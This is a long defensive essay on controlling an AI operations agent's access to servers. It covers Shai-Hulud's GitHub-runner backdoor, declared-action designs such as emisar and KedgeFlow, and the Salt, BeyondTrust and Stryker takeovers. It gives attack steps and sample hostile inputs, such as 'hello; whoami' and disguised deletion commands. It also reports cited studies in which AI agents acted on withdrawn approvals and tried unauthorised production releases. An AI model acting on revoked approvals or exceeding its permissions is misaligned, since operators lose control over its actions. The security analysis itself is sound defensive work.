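In November 2025, a worm turned its victims' computers into GitHub runners. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) analyses its code. The worm spread through npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, and infected 796 packages with a combined total of more than 20 million downloads a week. When a developer or an automated build installed one, a script ran before the installation finished. It stole passwords and keys, published them on GitHub, and used any npm credentials it found to infect up to 100 more packages.

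If it found a suitable GitHub token, it also set up a way back in:

1. It created a public repository in the account that the token belonged to, with a random 18-character name and GitHub's discussion feature turned on.
2. It asked GitHub for a token to register a runner there. This normally takes administrator rights, which the account had because it owned the new repository.
3. It downloaded GitHub's genuine runner software into a hidden directory and registered the machine under the name SHA1HULUD.
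4. It added a workflow that started whenever somebody opened a discussion in the repository.

The workflow's only important line was this:

```
run: echo ${{ github.event.discussion.body }}
```

GitHub inserts the discussion text into the command before the shell runs it. If somebody posts `hello; whoami`, the shell prints "hello" and then runs `whoami` as a second command. The attacker could control the machine by posting messages on GitHub. Since the repository was public, other GitHub users could presumably have done the same.

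In *How threat actors are using self-hosted GitHub Actions runners as backdoors*, Pellitteri and Lo Prete (2026) point out that all the traffic goes to github.com, so it looks like ordinary development work. As with a hijacked AWS connector, a firewall rule that allows the organization's own runner also allows the attacker's. The worm changed a setting so that programs it started could keep running after a job ended, but it didn't install the runner as a system service, so a reboot would have removed it.

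Datadog counted over 500 affected GitHub users in more than 150 organisations, and treats this as a minimum. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* later reported more than 30,000 repositories of stolen data, some of them duplicates. Only about 23% of the infections were on developers' own machines. Many of the others were in software build containers, which often exist for only a few minutes, so many of the rogue runners probably didn't last long.

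It is unclear how much the attacker used the runners. When Datadog published its analysis on 25 November, it believed that nobody had yet sent commands through them. Microsoft, whose analysis covers sightings up to 1 December, says it observed them being used to gather credentials, but gives no numbers or examples. The theft and the spread from package to package did not require a runner.

The worm also got its start through the right to add work. Wiz reports that the attacker first got in by abusing `pull_request_target`, a GitHub setting that can run a workflow with the repository's privileges when an outsider proposes a change. If the workflow then runs the outsider's code, that code can access the repository's secrets.

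Pellitteri and Lo Prete recommend checking the list of registered runners and GitHub's audit log for unfamiliar entries. But the shop's list wouldn't include a runner registered to an employee's personal repository, so the shop should also search the machines for runner programs in hidden directories.

GitHub's other main recommendation is to use a runner for one job and then wipe it. GitHub says it assigns only one job to a runner registered for single use, although Pellitteri and Lo Prete quote other GitHub guidance that is less certain. Wiping works well for build machines, but the shop can't wipe web-117 after every repair. It can at least separate builds from repairs by building its software and installing npm packages on machines that have no access to the web servers.

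## Declared actions checked on the host: emisar and related designs

With declared actions, the AI agent can only choose an action and fill in its arguments. The action starts a program directly and passes it each value as a single argument. If Shai-Hulud's runner had started `echo` this way, the attacker could not have run commands by posting on GitHub. Given the post `hello; whoami`, `echo` would have printed the text without running `whoami`.

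The designs described so far can all limit an agent to declared actions, through a forced command in SSH, a custom AWS document, a narrow MCP tool or a worker without a shell. Each enforces the limit in one place, so whoever controls that place can remove it. emisar, a connector built for AI agents, checks each request at its control plane and again on the host.

### The restart as a declared action

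emisar calls its connector a runner. An administrator installs it on each server with a single-use enrolment key. It dials out to emisar's control plane and opens no listening port. The AI agent talks to the control plane through MCP, where it can look up the available actions and request one.

Actions come in packs. A pack fixes the program, the form of its arguments, the risk level, the time limit and the amount of output, and it describes the side effects. The shop's restart might look like this, with an illustrative layout:

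```
id: shop.restart_web
description: Restart the web service on this host
side_effects: Requests in progress fail; pages are down for some seconds
risk: medium
execute:
  binary: /usr/bin/systemctl
  argv: ["restart", "{{ service }}"]
arguments:
  service: {type: string, enum: ["shop-web"], required: true}
timeout: {default: 30s, max: 60s}
output: {max_bytes: 16384, redact: ["password=\\S+"]}
```

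The AI agent sees the description and the argument, and sends a request such as:

```
{"action": "shop.restart_web", "runner": "web-117",
 "args": {"service": "shop-web"},
 "reason": "incident 5512: disk freed, service still returning errors"}
```

1. The control plane identifies the caller and checks which servers it may use. It then applies the shop's policy, which runs the request, denies it or holds it until a person approves.
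2. The control plane sends the request to web-117 over the connection that the runner already has open.
3. The runner computes a hash of the pack from the files on its disk. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. It has to match the one the control plane has marked as trusted.
4. The runner checks the arguments against the pack's schema, which is its list of permitted names, types and values. It also reduces options such as the time limit to the pack's maximum.
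5. The runner starts `systemctl` with the arguments `restart` and `shop-web`. emisar passes them as a list and never as a line of shell text.
6. The runner removes anything that matches the redaction patterns, returns the output and records the attempt in a local journal.

The list of permitted values matters even though no shell is involved, because `systemctl` accepts patterns. If the pack allowed any text as the service name, an AI agent could send `*` and restart every running service on the machine.

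### Which altered requests fail

Suppose a planted log line misleads the AI agent, or an intruder changes the request on its way to the host:

| Change | What the runner on the host does |
|---|---|
| `service` is `sshd` | Refuses, because the schema permits only `shop-web` |
| `service` is `shop-web; rm -rf /srv/images` | Refuses for the same reason |
| An extra argument, `force: true` | Refuses, because the pack doesn't define it |
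| The action is `shop.run_shell` | Refuses, because no installed pack contains it |
| The time limit is one hour | Shortens it to 60 seconds and runs the restart |
| Somebody has edited the pack on web-117 to start another program | Refuses, because the hash no longer matches |
| The same restart goes to web-118 | Runs it |
| The same restart arrives 50 times | Runs it each time |

The runner on web-118 cannot detect that web-118 is healthy. emisar describes the runner as "not a policy engine". It checks whether a request fits the declaration, and the control plane decides whether the request should run. The shop therefore needs a central rule about how many servers the AI agent may restart, and how often.

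*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example of such rules. Its design scores each proposed change by how many systems it affects, how hard it is to undo, what data it exposes, what extra privileges it needs and how uncertain the evidence is. Restarting a single service that stores no data needs only an automatic policy check. For a batch of restarts, the AI agent may write the request, but a person has to submit it. An AI agent may never delete audit logs. To follow that last rule, the shop's clean-up action would have to name the directories it may empty and leave out the one with the audit records.

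The hash covers only the pack, so it doesn't reveal a change to a program stored elsewhere on the disk. If `clear_old_logs` starts `/usr/local/sbin/clear-old-logs` and somebody has replaced that file, the pack still matches its hash. Including the script in the pack would allow the hash check to detect the change, unless the intruder has root access and can replace the runner too.

### Requests that the control plane can't invent

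An intruder in emisar's control plane could approve requests as well as send them. The runners accept only declared actions, so the intruder still couldn't run `rm -rf /`, which AWS's general-purpose document would allow. But they could restart the web service on all 200 servers at once, because each request would be valid.

emisar has an optional setting for this case. The shop can configure its runners to accept only requests that carry a signature from a program called the bridge, which connects the AI agent to the control plane. The bridge signs the request with a private key that the control plane doesn't have, and the runner checks the signature before it starts anything. According to emisar, the control plane then cannot invent a permitted call or widen one. It could still refuse to deliver a request. The shop should also find out how the runner treats a signed request that arrives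 twice, since a repeated restart is neither invented nor wider than the original.

The signature can be trusted only if the machine holding the key is secure. emisar designed the bridge for AI agents that run on the customer's computers, while remote agents log in to the control plane with OAuth. The shop's AI agent runs at a vendor, so the shop would have to put the bridge and its key at the vendor or route requests through a bridge of its own. A misled AI agent can also have the bridge sign a harmful request. The signature proves only where a request came from, so the schema still has to limit what the request can do.

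NetDefense, which manages firewalls remotely, arranges the keys differently. Its control plane signs each command, and the server that relays commands to the firewalls can check signatures but can't create them. This protects customers if an intruder takes over the relay, but an intruder in the control plane could still sign any command.

Other products share parts of emisar's design. Datadog, a monitoring company, decides centrally who may run which action, and a separate list in a configuration file on the customer's machine restricts what its runner will accept. The Go software library described in pkg.go.dev's *spec* (2026) builds one catalogue into both the control plane and the program on the host, which refuses a request if the two catalogues differ. OliveTin's *Restart a systemd service* declares an action with just a title and the line `systemctl restart httpd`. Another action on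 the same page logs in to a second server as root over SSH. That action is also declared, but an intruder on the machine that runs it could use the root login to do anything on the second server.

emisar is open about what its design leaves to the customer. It doesn't isolate the programs it starts, replace ordinary Linux permissions or make a permitted destructive action harmless. If the shop declares an action that deletes any path the AI agent names, the runner will carry it out faithfully. Installation needs attention as well. The installer checks the release's signature if GitHub's command-line tool is present. Without that tool it asks before continuing with only a checksum, and in unattended mode it prints a warning and continues. A script that installs emisar on 200 servers would probably use unattended mode, so the shop should install GitHub's tool first.

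The control plane and the runner both keep records. The control plane's record includes requests that policy denied or that are still waiting. Each entry in the runner's journal contains a hash of the previous entry, so an edit in the middle breaks the chain. An intruder with root access could rewrite the entire journal, but it would then no longer match the control plane's record.

### When the approved action and the executed action differ

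An engineer who approves a restart expects that restart to run once, on that server. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in which AI agent products carried out actions their users had not approved. OpenClaw could run a command on a different machine from the one the user had approved it for. It would also run an approved `sh ./script.sh` even if somebody had rewritten the script after the approval. Cursor, a coding tool, left out some of a command's arguments when it showed the command for approval.

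In 12 of the 17 cases, the approval had never covered everything the product did, and nothing changed between approval and execution. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro selected cases of this kind, so the collection is weak evidence of how common they are. It does show that a check of an approval against the request can easily be incomplete.

KedgeFlow is a design for making that check complete. He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, its developers, start from three failures:

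- **Changed parameters.** The AI agent has permission to restart web-117 and presents it with a request to restart the database server.
- **Double use.** Two tasks present the same permission at the same moment, and two separate checks each find it unused.
- **A retry after a lost reply.** The AI agent asks for the oldest log file to be deleted, and the connection fails before the answer arrives. If the deletion succeeded, sending the request again deletes a second file.

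In KedgeFlow, the AI agent has no credentials for the server. It writes a proposal that fixes the caller, the action, the target and every parameter. The control plane checks the proposal against policy and evidence, then signs a permission that contains the proposal's hash. It also creates a single-use allowance in etcd, a database that several machines keep in agreement.

The AI agent presents the permission and the request to a gateway, which proceeds in a fixed order:

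1. It compares the request with the permission, field by field. A different server or parameter fails here, before the allowance is touched.
2. It marks the allowance as used in one indivisible database operation. If two requests arrive together, only one can succeed.
3. It obtains a credential for the target system.
4. It checks that the policy still stands, and sends the request.
5. It records the result, or "Unknown" if no answer arrives.

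The allowance stays used whatever the outcome. If the control plane replaces an unused permission, the new one refers to the same allowance, so reissuing it doesn't allow a second run. After a lost reply, somebody has to establish what happened before the AI agent may try again. This is safe but slow, and if the target can't report what it did, the outcome may stay unknown indefinitely. For an operation that's harmless to repeat, such as setting the log level to `info`, the shop might reasonably prefer a retry.

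To test whether a permission could be used twice, He and Yu had 32 or 128 callers compete for each of 82 permissions. Of the 6,560 attempts, 82 succeeded, one per permission. When 32 identical calls reached the gateway together, one took effect and the gateway refused the other 31. In another test, the target made the change and then returned an error. The gateway recorded the outcome as unknown and refused a second attempt.

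All the tests ran on a single Mac with three copies of etcd and an imitation of the target system. A script played the compromised AI agent, so the tests don't measure how often a real one would misbehave. etcd is designed to make operations like step 2 indivisible, so the tests mainly confirm that the code uses it correctly. He and Yu didn't crash the gateway halfway through a request or cut the network between the database's copies, which is when such systems usually fail. The gateway also has to be the only way in, because an AI agent that finds an administrator's password can bypass it.

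One of the twelve attack tests succeeded, as He and Yu intended. They deliberately wrote a policy that allowed an undesirable action, taking a machine out of service. The control plane issued a valid permission, the gateway verified it, and the action took effect. Every check after the policy decision compares the request with what somebody authorised, so a bad authorisation passes them all.

Two authorisations that are reasonable separately can cause harm together. He and Yu describe a service that has three machines and needs at least two. If one AI agent gets permission to take the first machine out of service and another gets permission for the second, the service fails even though each permission is used only once. KedgeFlow doesn't yet handle this case, which would need the control plane to reserve capacity across permissions. The shop has 200 web servers and can spare more of them,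 but the same problem would appear if AI agents were repairing many of them after a bad software release.

### Approvals that someone withdraws

An approval can also become invalid before the action runs, either because the engineer withdraws it or because the facts behind it change. Santos-Grueiro tested how AI agents respond when either happens partway through a task. The task instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions held.

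Most of the AI agents went ahead when they weren't notified that the approval had changed. One running GPT-5.6 Sol made the unauthorised change in 25 of 36 trials, and one running Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. When they were notified, the figures fell to one and zero. Notices help, but an approval can disappear after the agent last looks, so the system that makes the change has to check the approval too.

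In a separate test, AI agents fixed bugs in a program and published the result. Three models made a total of twelve attempts to publish to production after the approval was no longer valid. A release service that checked only whether the code was up to date published all twelve, while one that also checked the approval in the same operation published none. In eleven of the twelve cases, the agent then followed its instructions and published to a test environment for which it had separate approval. An agent can therefore continue working after a refusal if its instructions name an acceptable alternative.

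Strict checks can block requests when several concern the same thing. Santos-Grueiro's system ties each approval to a version of the resource, so that nobody changes something the approver hasn't seen. When sixteen requests to change one record arrived together, the first succeeded and the other fifteen were then out of date. The shop would need to choose carefully which facts an approval depends on. "The disk is more than 95% full" is a useful condition, because if somebody else cleaned up the disk first, the AI agent's clean-up would be cancelled. The exact contents of the log directory would be a poor choice, since they change every second and the approval would never be valid.

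### How much security the checks buy, and what they cost

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured a similar combination of checks. Separation of duties is the accounting rule that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. In Jing's system, one component drafts an action, a second judges it against fixed rules, a third carries it out and a fourth reviews the log. Actions can be written as shell text or in a structured form that has an operation from a fixed list, full file paths and typed arguments. Each approval can be used only once and covers only the exact bytes that will run.

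Jing wrote 313 test cases. They include 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous commands and 122 dangerous commands in disguise, for example with an unusual spelling of a protected path. The rest tamper with an action after its approval or break part of the system on purpose. Jing ran them against eight versions of the system, from no protection to all of it. These are four of the eight:

| Version | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks refused |
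|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four components | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four components and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last step, from 30.8% to 7.7%, comes entirely from the sandbox, in which the operating system restricts where a program may write. The rules missed many disguised paths, but the operating system works out which file a path refers to and applies the restriction to that file. emisar likewise recommends running its actions inside a separate sandbox.

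The 11.1% is six refused tasks out of 54, and the approval rules caused none of the refusals. The rules allowed work in a temporary directory where the sandbox didn't permit writing. Matching the approval rules to the sandbox's permissions might prevent many of these refusals. The shop could make the same mistake by declaring an action that clears `/var/log/shop` and then running it under an account that can't delete files there, and it would discover the problem during an outage.

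The full system still accepted shell text, so its results don't directly test a catalogue like emisar's. The version closest to such a catalogue accepted only structured actions and permitted four of 18 attacks. Eighteen attacks are too few to support a strong conclusion, and Jing's fixed list included general operations on any file path, which are much broader than restarting one named service.

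Several of the figures also need care. If the rules called for a person's approval, Jing counted the action as permitted, assuming that the AI agent would approve its own request. A company with an engineer on call to review these requests should do better. The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox. Jing then ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, and five of the 66 that gave a usable result (7.6%) took effect. The model had not predicted that any of those five would succeed, so the close match is partly luck. One of the five deleted a file on a different drive, which the sandbox should have prevented. All the tests ran on one Windows computer.

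The same counting rule affects Jing's comparison with instructions alone. Three current models received a prompt requiring approval before any dangerous action, and between 89.8% and 100% of the disguised attacks were counted as getting through, including some that were requests for approval. Even so, an engineer can't rely on instructions alone, because the models gave the same answer in all five repetitions of a case only 49% to 71% of the time.

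The tests also found four faults in Jing's code that design reviews had missed. An early version compared the approval with the description of an action instead of the file about to run, so in two of seven attempts an attacker could get approval for a harmless script, swap it for another and delete a file. A later version let an attacker use an approval twice. A third fault, a programming error, made the system reject legitimate actions, which looked like strictness in the overall results. The fourth made the log lose up to 31% of its entries when eight processes wrote to it at once. Jing fixed all four. A company that builds its own version of these checks should expect similar faults and should test by letting attacks run against disposable files.

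### Incidents that the catalogue doesn't cover

A catalogue contains only the repairs that somebody thought of beforehand, and serious outages are often unexpected. Suppose the web service on web-117 has crashed repeatedly, and Linux has filled the disk by saving a copy of the service's memory to `/var/crash` each time. `clear_old_logs` doesn't touch that directory, so the AI agent can restart the service but can't free the space, whereas an engineer with a shell could delete the files in seconds.

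A partial solution is to declare many more actions that read from the server than actions that change it. The AI agent could have actions that list the largest files anywhere on the disk, read any service's log and show which processes hold deleted files open. Kiro's AI agent mostly just read data, so a catalogue with many read actions would probably cover most of an investigation. The AI agent could then tell the engineer exactly which files to remove. Reading still carries risk, because logs and configuration files can contain passwords and customer data. emisar redacts only the patterns that somebody has listed, and it keeps the output it returns in its run history.

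Some declared repairs also work for causes nobody foresaw. If a web server has deleted a huge log but still holds it open, the disk space stays occupied and no directory listing shows the file. `shop.restart_web` releases the space by restarting the server, even if the action's author never considered this problem.

For the rest, the shop could open a shell for a limited time. emisar has a pack that runs arbitrary shell commands, but it is intended only for test systems. Policy denies it by default, and emisar tells customers not to install it on production servers. In an emergency, the shop would therefore need a second channel, such as the SSH broker's ten-minute certificate. It would be safer to give that certificate to the engineer and have the AI agent only suggest commands.

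*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu) argues against any emergency route that bypasses the checks, because it would also bypass the record of who did what and why. The paper proposes sending emergency work through the same boundary with a narrow, short-lived permission and requiring a review afterwards. Its prototype handled 2,500 requests on one workstation with simulated targets, which doesn't show how the design would work during an outage that may include the control plane itself. emisar partly addresses this case with a command, described in its June 2026 documentation, that lets someone logged in to a host run a declared action without the control plane.

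After the incident, the shop can declare a `clear_crash_files` action limited to `/var/crash`. The AI agent can draft it, since emisar publishes instructions for AI agents on writing packs. The new pack can't run until somebody marks it as trusted. That person should check the arguments most closely, because an action that takes any command as text would give the AI agent a root shell again, and the shop may be tempted to declare one after a few frustrating nights.

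## When the control plane is taken over: Salt, BeyondTrust and Stryker

emisar's signed requests are a precaution against an outsider who takes over the control plane. Outsiders have gained that kind of authority in several systems that manage large numbers of machines. In 2020 they did it to users of Salt, a tool for configuring servers. In 2024 they did it to BeyondTrust, whose software lets support staff operate other people's computers, and in 2026 to Stryker, a medical technology company that managed its staff's devices through a Microsoft service. None of these systems was a channel for an AI agent, but each had a central service whose orders many machines carried out, as most channels for AI agents do.

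### Salt, 2020: root on every server through one flaw

Each server that Salt manages runs a connector, called a minion, which connects out to a central server called the master. The managed servers need no listening ports for this. The master listens on port 4505, where minions receive commands, and port 4506, where they report back. A single command can run on every minion.

In March 2020 the security company F-Secure told SaltStack, the company behind Salt, about a flaw now known as CVE-2020-11651. The master answers some requests from callers who haven't logged in. According to F-Secure's *SaltStack authorization bypass*, the code for those requests also exposed two internal functions by mistake. `_send_pub` sends a command directly to the publishing port, and the minions run it as root. `_prep_auth_info` gives the caller the key that the master's administrator uses. Anyone who could connect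 to port 4506 therefore had root access to the master and every server connected to it.

F-Secure found more than 6,000 Salt masters open to the internet. Exploiting the OpenSSH flaw took thousands of carefully timed attempts, but F-Secure expected any competent hacker to have a completely reliable attack on Salt within 24 hours. In *New vulnerabilities make exposed Salt hosts easy targets*, Pilkey (2020) quotes the advice of F-Secure consultant Olle Segerdahl: "Patch by Friday or compromised by Monday." SaltStack released a fix on Wednesday 29 April, F-Secure published its advisory the next day, and the attacks came on Sunday.

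Many administrators hadn't heard about the fix. *Salt incident*, by the blog host Ghost, reports that SaltStack's message to about 6,000 members of its Slack community drew six responses. *SaltStack CVE-2020-11651 and CVE-2020-11652 incident*, by Xen Orchestra, which makes software for managing virtual machines, reports that the company relied on automatic updates, but its Linux distribution hadn't yet packaged the fix.

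The malware turned off firewalls, stopped web servers and used the freed processors to mine cryptocurrency. *Salt Incident*, by the search company Algolia, says an engineer's phone rang at 3:12 AM Paris time as servers were shutting down one by one. Nobody could log in to them, and the engineers first suspected a network failure. The attack reached more than 500 servers, under 20% of the fleet, and the team rebooted the last of them seven hours after the first alert.

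Ghost's engineers also woke to alerts, at 1:30 AM UTC. They first investigated their cloud provider's network and an unrelated attack on a customer's site, then found the real cause at 7:52 and took the master offline at 9:15. At Xen Orchestra, nobody noticed for about six hours. Rebooting the virtual machines seemed to solve the problem, and the engineers didn't identify Salt as the cause until the same symptoms returned four hours later on a development machine that was still running its minion.

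These companies found out because the malware was disruptive. An intruder who quietly copied databases would not have set off those alerts, and F-Secure identified no log that reliably records the attack.

A firewall rule that admitted only the company's own servers to the master's two ports would have kept the attackers out, even without the patch. F-Secure recommended such a rule along with the patch because it didn't consider Salt's login checks robust enough for a hostile network. Ghost had followed Salt's documentation, which called for open ports. Outbound connections had removed the listening ports from hundreds of servers, but the master, which could command all of them, still had two.

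### BeyondTrust, December 2024: one key, 17 customers

BeyondTrust's Remote Support lets a support worker control a user's screen and files remotely. Some customers run the software themselves, and others use instances that BeyondTrust hosts. In December 2024, attackers used a stolen BeyondTrust key to get into hosted instances belonging to 17 customers, including the US Treasury.

BeyondTrust first saw unusual activity on one customer's instance on 2 December, Cybersecurity Dive reports. On 5 December it found that the attack had affected several customers, revoked the key and suspended their instances. According to CRN's *BeyondTrust Discloses Compromise Of Remote Support Software*, the company said it notified "known impacted customers" that day. The US Treasury, however, told the Senate that BeyondTrust notified it on 8 December. Perhaps BeyondTrust hadn't yet recognised the Treasury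 as a victim on the 5th.

BeyondTrust took three days to revoke the key after the first sign of the attackers on 2 December. The attackers may have had the key for longer, because they could have obtained it before anyone noticed them.

The key belonged to BeyondTrust's infrastructure. WA SOC's *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025), a summary from the Western Australian government's security centre, explains that the attackers used the key to reset the passwords of the application's local accounts. With a new password, an attacker could log in much as a real support worker would. The US Treasury reported that the attackers overrode the service's security and reached workstations and unclassified documents. It attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and China denied the accusation.

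How the attackers obtained the key is less clear. During its investigation, BeyondTrust found and patched two flaws that allowed outsiders to run commands through its software, but Cybersecurity Dive notes that the company didn't specifically explain their role. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-1731* states that the attackers used both flaws to breach the Treasury, and that exploiting the more serious one also required another flaw, unknown at the time. If that is right, the attackers started by exploiting software flaws and then used the stolen key, which patching the flaws wouldn't have invalidated.

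The Treasury couldn't revoke a key that belonged to its supplier. Avishai Avivi of the security company SafeBreach, who was commenting from outside the investigation, argues in Computer Weekly's *US Treasury incident a clear warning on supply chain security in 2025* that the Treasury or its support provider could have prevented the break-in by letting support staff connect only from listed addresses. That is a sensible setting, but it would have helped only if the stolen key couldn't also be used to change the list.

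Organizations that host such a tool themselves face the same problem as Salt's users. Rapid7 describes a critical flaw, found in the same product in 2026, that lets someone run code without logging in. After further flaws were found in the product's login check, Health-ISAC's *BeyondTrust Patches Critical Authentication Bypass Flaws* (2026) advised hospitals to patch the software, move it behind a VPN or firewall, and separate it from medical devices and patient records.

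Attackers can still use a supplier's credentials to reach its customers. In October 2026, ConnectWise suspended its Cloud Backup service after IT service providers reported that an attacker had used compromised credentials to enter their customers' Microsoft 365 accounts (Jones, 2026, *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users*). Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to a group it calls Storm-0940, which used an AI system to speed it up. If attackers work faster, they can do more harm to customers during a three-day response.

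### Stryker, March 2026: a valid order to erase the device

Stryker used Microsoft Intune, a cloud service for setting up and controlling employees' computers and phones. An administrator can use it to wipe a device remotely, for example after a theft. On 11 March 2026, an intruder sent the wipe command to devices across the company.

Fixed Intel's *Stryker attack wiped tens of thousands of devices, no malware needed* reproduces BleepingComputer's account, which draws on a source familiar with the attack. According to that source, the intruder compromised an administrator's account, created a new Global Administrator (the most powerful role in a company's Microsoft account) and wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 AM UTC. Some of them were employees' own phones and computers, which lost personal data.

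Handala, the group that took responsibility, claimed much more. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes its claim to have erased over 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices and shut Stryker's offices in 79 countries, though Stryker's website listed 61. The group also claimed to have stolen 50 terabytes of data, but investigators had found no sign of this when BleepingComputer published its report. The US Justice Department says Iran's intelligence ministry controlled the website where Handala claimed the attack.

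Stryker at first reported finding no malware. On 23 March, its *Customer Updates* (2026) corrected this, reporting that the intruder had used a malicious file to run commands and hide activity, though the file couldn't spread. The wiping itself needed no malware, because Intune delivered a legitimate command with valid authority. The updates don't give the time when Stryker detected the attack. The wiping went on for three hours, and employees in several countries found their devices blank.

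Stryker took about a month to recover. *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* (Whooley, 2026) reported on 10 April that all operations were running again. Stryker's *Form 10-Q* (2026) attributes part of that quarter's fall in profit margin to idle factories.

These were mostly staff laptops and phones, so the case applies to production hosts only by analogy. A wiped laptop stops one person from working, and the shop could replace a wiped web server from a stored image in minutes. But if an intruder wiped all 200 servers at once, the shop would close, and it could lose the data in its databases.

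The Intune wipe command was in effect a declared action. Microsoft had defined it in advance, it took no shell text, and the devices that ran it were working as designed. A check on the device against a catalogue of declared actions would have accepted it.

### Software flaws and stolen authority

Salt's users could close the flaw with a patch or a firewall rule, but Stryker had no comparable flaw to patch in the wipe command. At BeyondTrust, revoking the key stopped its use, whether or not a software flaw had exposed it.

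Updating Salt might also not have been enough, because an intruder who had already obtained the Salt master's key or copied other secrets from the servers could still have used them. Algolia therefore replaced the secrets on all its servers and planned to reinstall every server that had been in contact with Salt. It also restricted the access keys of its central services to the addresses of the servers that use them, so that a stolen key won't work from elsewhere.

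Companies can guard against stolen authority by having fewer powerful accounts and making them harder to steal or use. After the Stryker attack, CISA (2026) advised companies to give each administrator only the permissions the job needs, require phishing-resistant login methods, and require a second administrator to approve sensitive actions. TrustedSec's *Hardening Intune* recommends that administrators activate their rights only when needed instead of holding them permanently, with a one-hour limit for Global Administrators.

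This makes an idle account less useful to a thief. It doesn't help much once the thief has activated the rights, because an hour at the rate reported for Stryker is enough to wipe about 27,000 devices. At that rate, the shop would lose its 200 servers in under half a minute. A ten-minute SSH certificate has the same weakness.

### What an intruder gains in each design

The table shows what the 200 web servers would do if an outsider took over the central part of the shop's channel, and what on the shop's side could still stop the outsider.

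| What the intruder controls | What the intruder can do | What can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A bastion that only relays (ProxyJump) | Try to connect to the web servers | Each server's SSH login |
| A bastion that logs in itself | Use its stored credential on every server that accepts it | Forced commands and account limits on the servers |
| A broker's signing key | Log in as any account that accepts the broker's certificates | Limits on those Linux accounts |
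| The shop's AWS account, with Systems Manager | Run any text as root on all 200 at once | Nothing in the connector |
| The far end of an MCP tunnel | Call the tools on the shop's MCP server | The server's OAuth check and its list of tools |
| A job queue | Give any worker a job | A worker that has no shell and checks arguments |
| emisar's control plane, without signed requests | Run any declared action on any server | The limits in the packs |
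| emisar's control plane, with signed requests | Withhold requests, or deliver those the bridge has signed | The signature check and the packs |

Taking over a ProxyJump bastion does the least damage, because the bastion has no authority of its own to steal. But in every design, an outsider who takes over the vendor can do whatever the AI agent is allowed to do.

A stolen signing key does more lasting harm than a break-in at the proxy. The thief can sign certificates on their own computer and make them valid for years, and the broker has no record of them. Locking the thief out of the broker doesn't cancel those certificates. The company has to remove the CA's public key from every server and install a new one, and the AI agent can't log in with a certificate until that is done. If the broker also relays sessions and the servers accept SSH only from the proxy, the thief must also get through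 the proxy.

Systems Manager most resembles Salt, because its connector also runs as root whatever the central service sends. But AWS, rather than the shop, runs and patches the service that listens for connections. An attacker is more likely to take over the shop's AWS account, as one did with an administrator's account at Stryker, than to break into AWS itself. An attacker inside AWS could command many customers' servers, and the shop could do nothing to prevent it.

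An MCP tunnel is as dangerous as Systems Manager if its tool list includes `run_command`, and much less dangerous if it has only narrow tools. The OAuth check may not stop an intruder who controls the provider's systems, because those systems handle the tokens.

With a queue, an intruder's jobs can run after the intruder has lost access. A GitHub job waiting for an offline server may run after the shop has recovered the account, so the shop has to empty the queue before it reconnects the workers. GitHub at least keeps the job's text, which investigators can read. Salt's master also saves its commands as jobs, but F-Secure warned that an attack could have taken place even if no suspicious jobs were found.

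A shop that includes an action such as `wipe_server` in its emisar catalogue would be exposed to the same kind of control-plane takeover as Stryker, unless its runners require signed requests. The shop should leave such an action out and have an engineer rebuild servers by another route.

### A second administrator's approval

CISA recommends Intune's Multi Admin Approval feature as a safeguard. One administrator requests a protected action with a written reason, another approves it, and the first then selects "Complete" to carry it out. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* specifies that even a Global Administrator needs another administrator's approval.

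Microsoft had extended the feature to device wipes by September 2025, six months before the attack (van der Woude, 2025, *Preventing accidental device wipe with multiple administrative approval in Microsoft Intune*). A company has to turn it on, and CISA's alert doesn't mention whether Stryker had. The feature could have stopped an intruder who had a single administrator's account, and it might have delayed one with more accounts.

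But Microsoft's rule requires two accounts, and one person can control both. The intruder at Stryker reportedly had one administrator's account and created another. The approvers belong to an ordinary security group, and a Global Administrator can normally change its membership, so the intruder could probably have added the new account and used it to approve the wipe. To prevent this, the shop should keep its approvers' accounts where the administrators who request changes can't edit them.

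If one action requires approval, every other action with the same effect should require it too. In March 2026 an administrator noted on a Microsoft page (2026) that Intune's approval feature didn't cover Autopilot reset, and that resetting many devices could do as much damage as wiping them. The shop would make a similar mistake by requiring approval for `clear_old_logs` while the AI agent could still send `AWS-RunShellScript`.

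Requiring approval causes delays. According to Microsoft, Intune doesn't notify approvers about new requests, so an administrator with an urgent one has to contact them directly. A request that nobody processes expires after three days. For the full disk on web-117, that would mean a phone call at 2:40 AM. The shop could reasonably let the AI agent clean up one server without approval and require a second person for anything that touches several servers, changes permissions or can't be undone. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports similar advice from Microsoft, which suggests requiring approval first for wipes, script deployments and changes to administrators' roles.

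Approval inside the control plane wouldn't have helped Salt's users, because the attackers put their commands directly on the publishing port and would have bypassed it. To withstand a flaw like that, the hosts have to verify the second person's approval, for instance by checking a signature made with a key that the control plane doesn't have.

### Separate control planes for separate groups

The shop could have four control planes with 50 web servers each, instead of one for all 200. An intruder who took over one could then command only a quarter of the servers.

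The incidents offer some support for this. Xen Orchestra didn't use Salt on its XCP-ng machines, which host virtual machines, and the attack didn't reach them. Stryker reported that products running on Amazon's and Google's clouds kept working because they were separate from its internal Microsoft systems. One of those products, Vocera Ease, used Microsoft's Entra ID for logins. Stryker says the attack didn't affect that component, but the link shows that seemingly separate systems can depend on the same accounts.

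Such links can undo the benefit. If one administrator account works on all four of the shop's control planes, an attacker who steals it can reach all four. The AI agent could also link them, because it needs access to every group. The vendor could give the agent a separate credential for each group and release only the one each alert requires, but an attacker who compromised the vendor might still obtain all four credentials.

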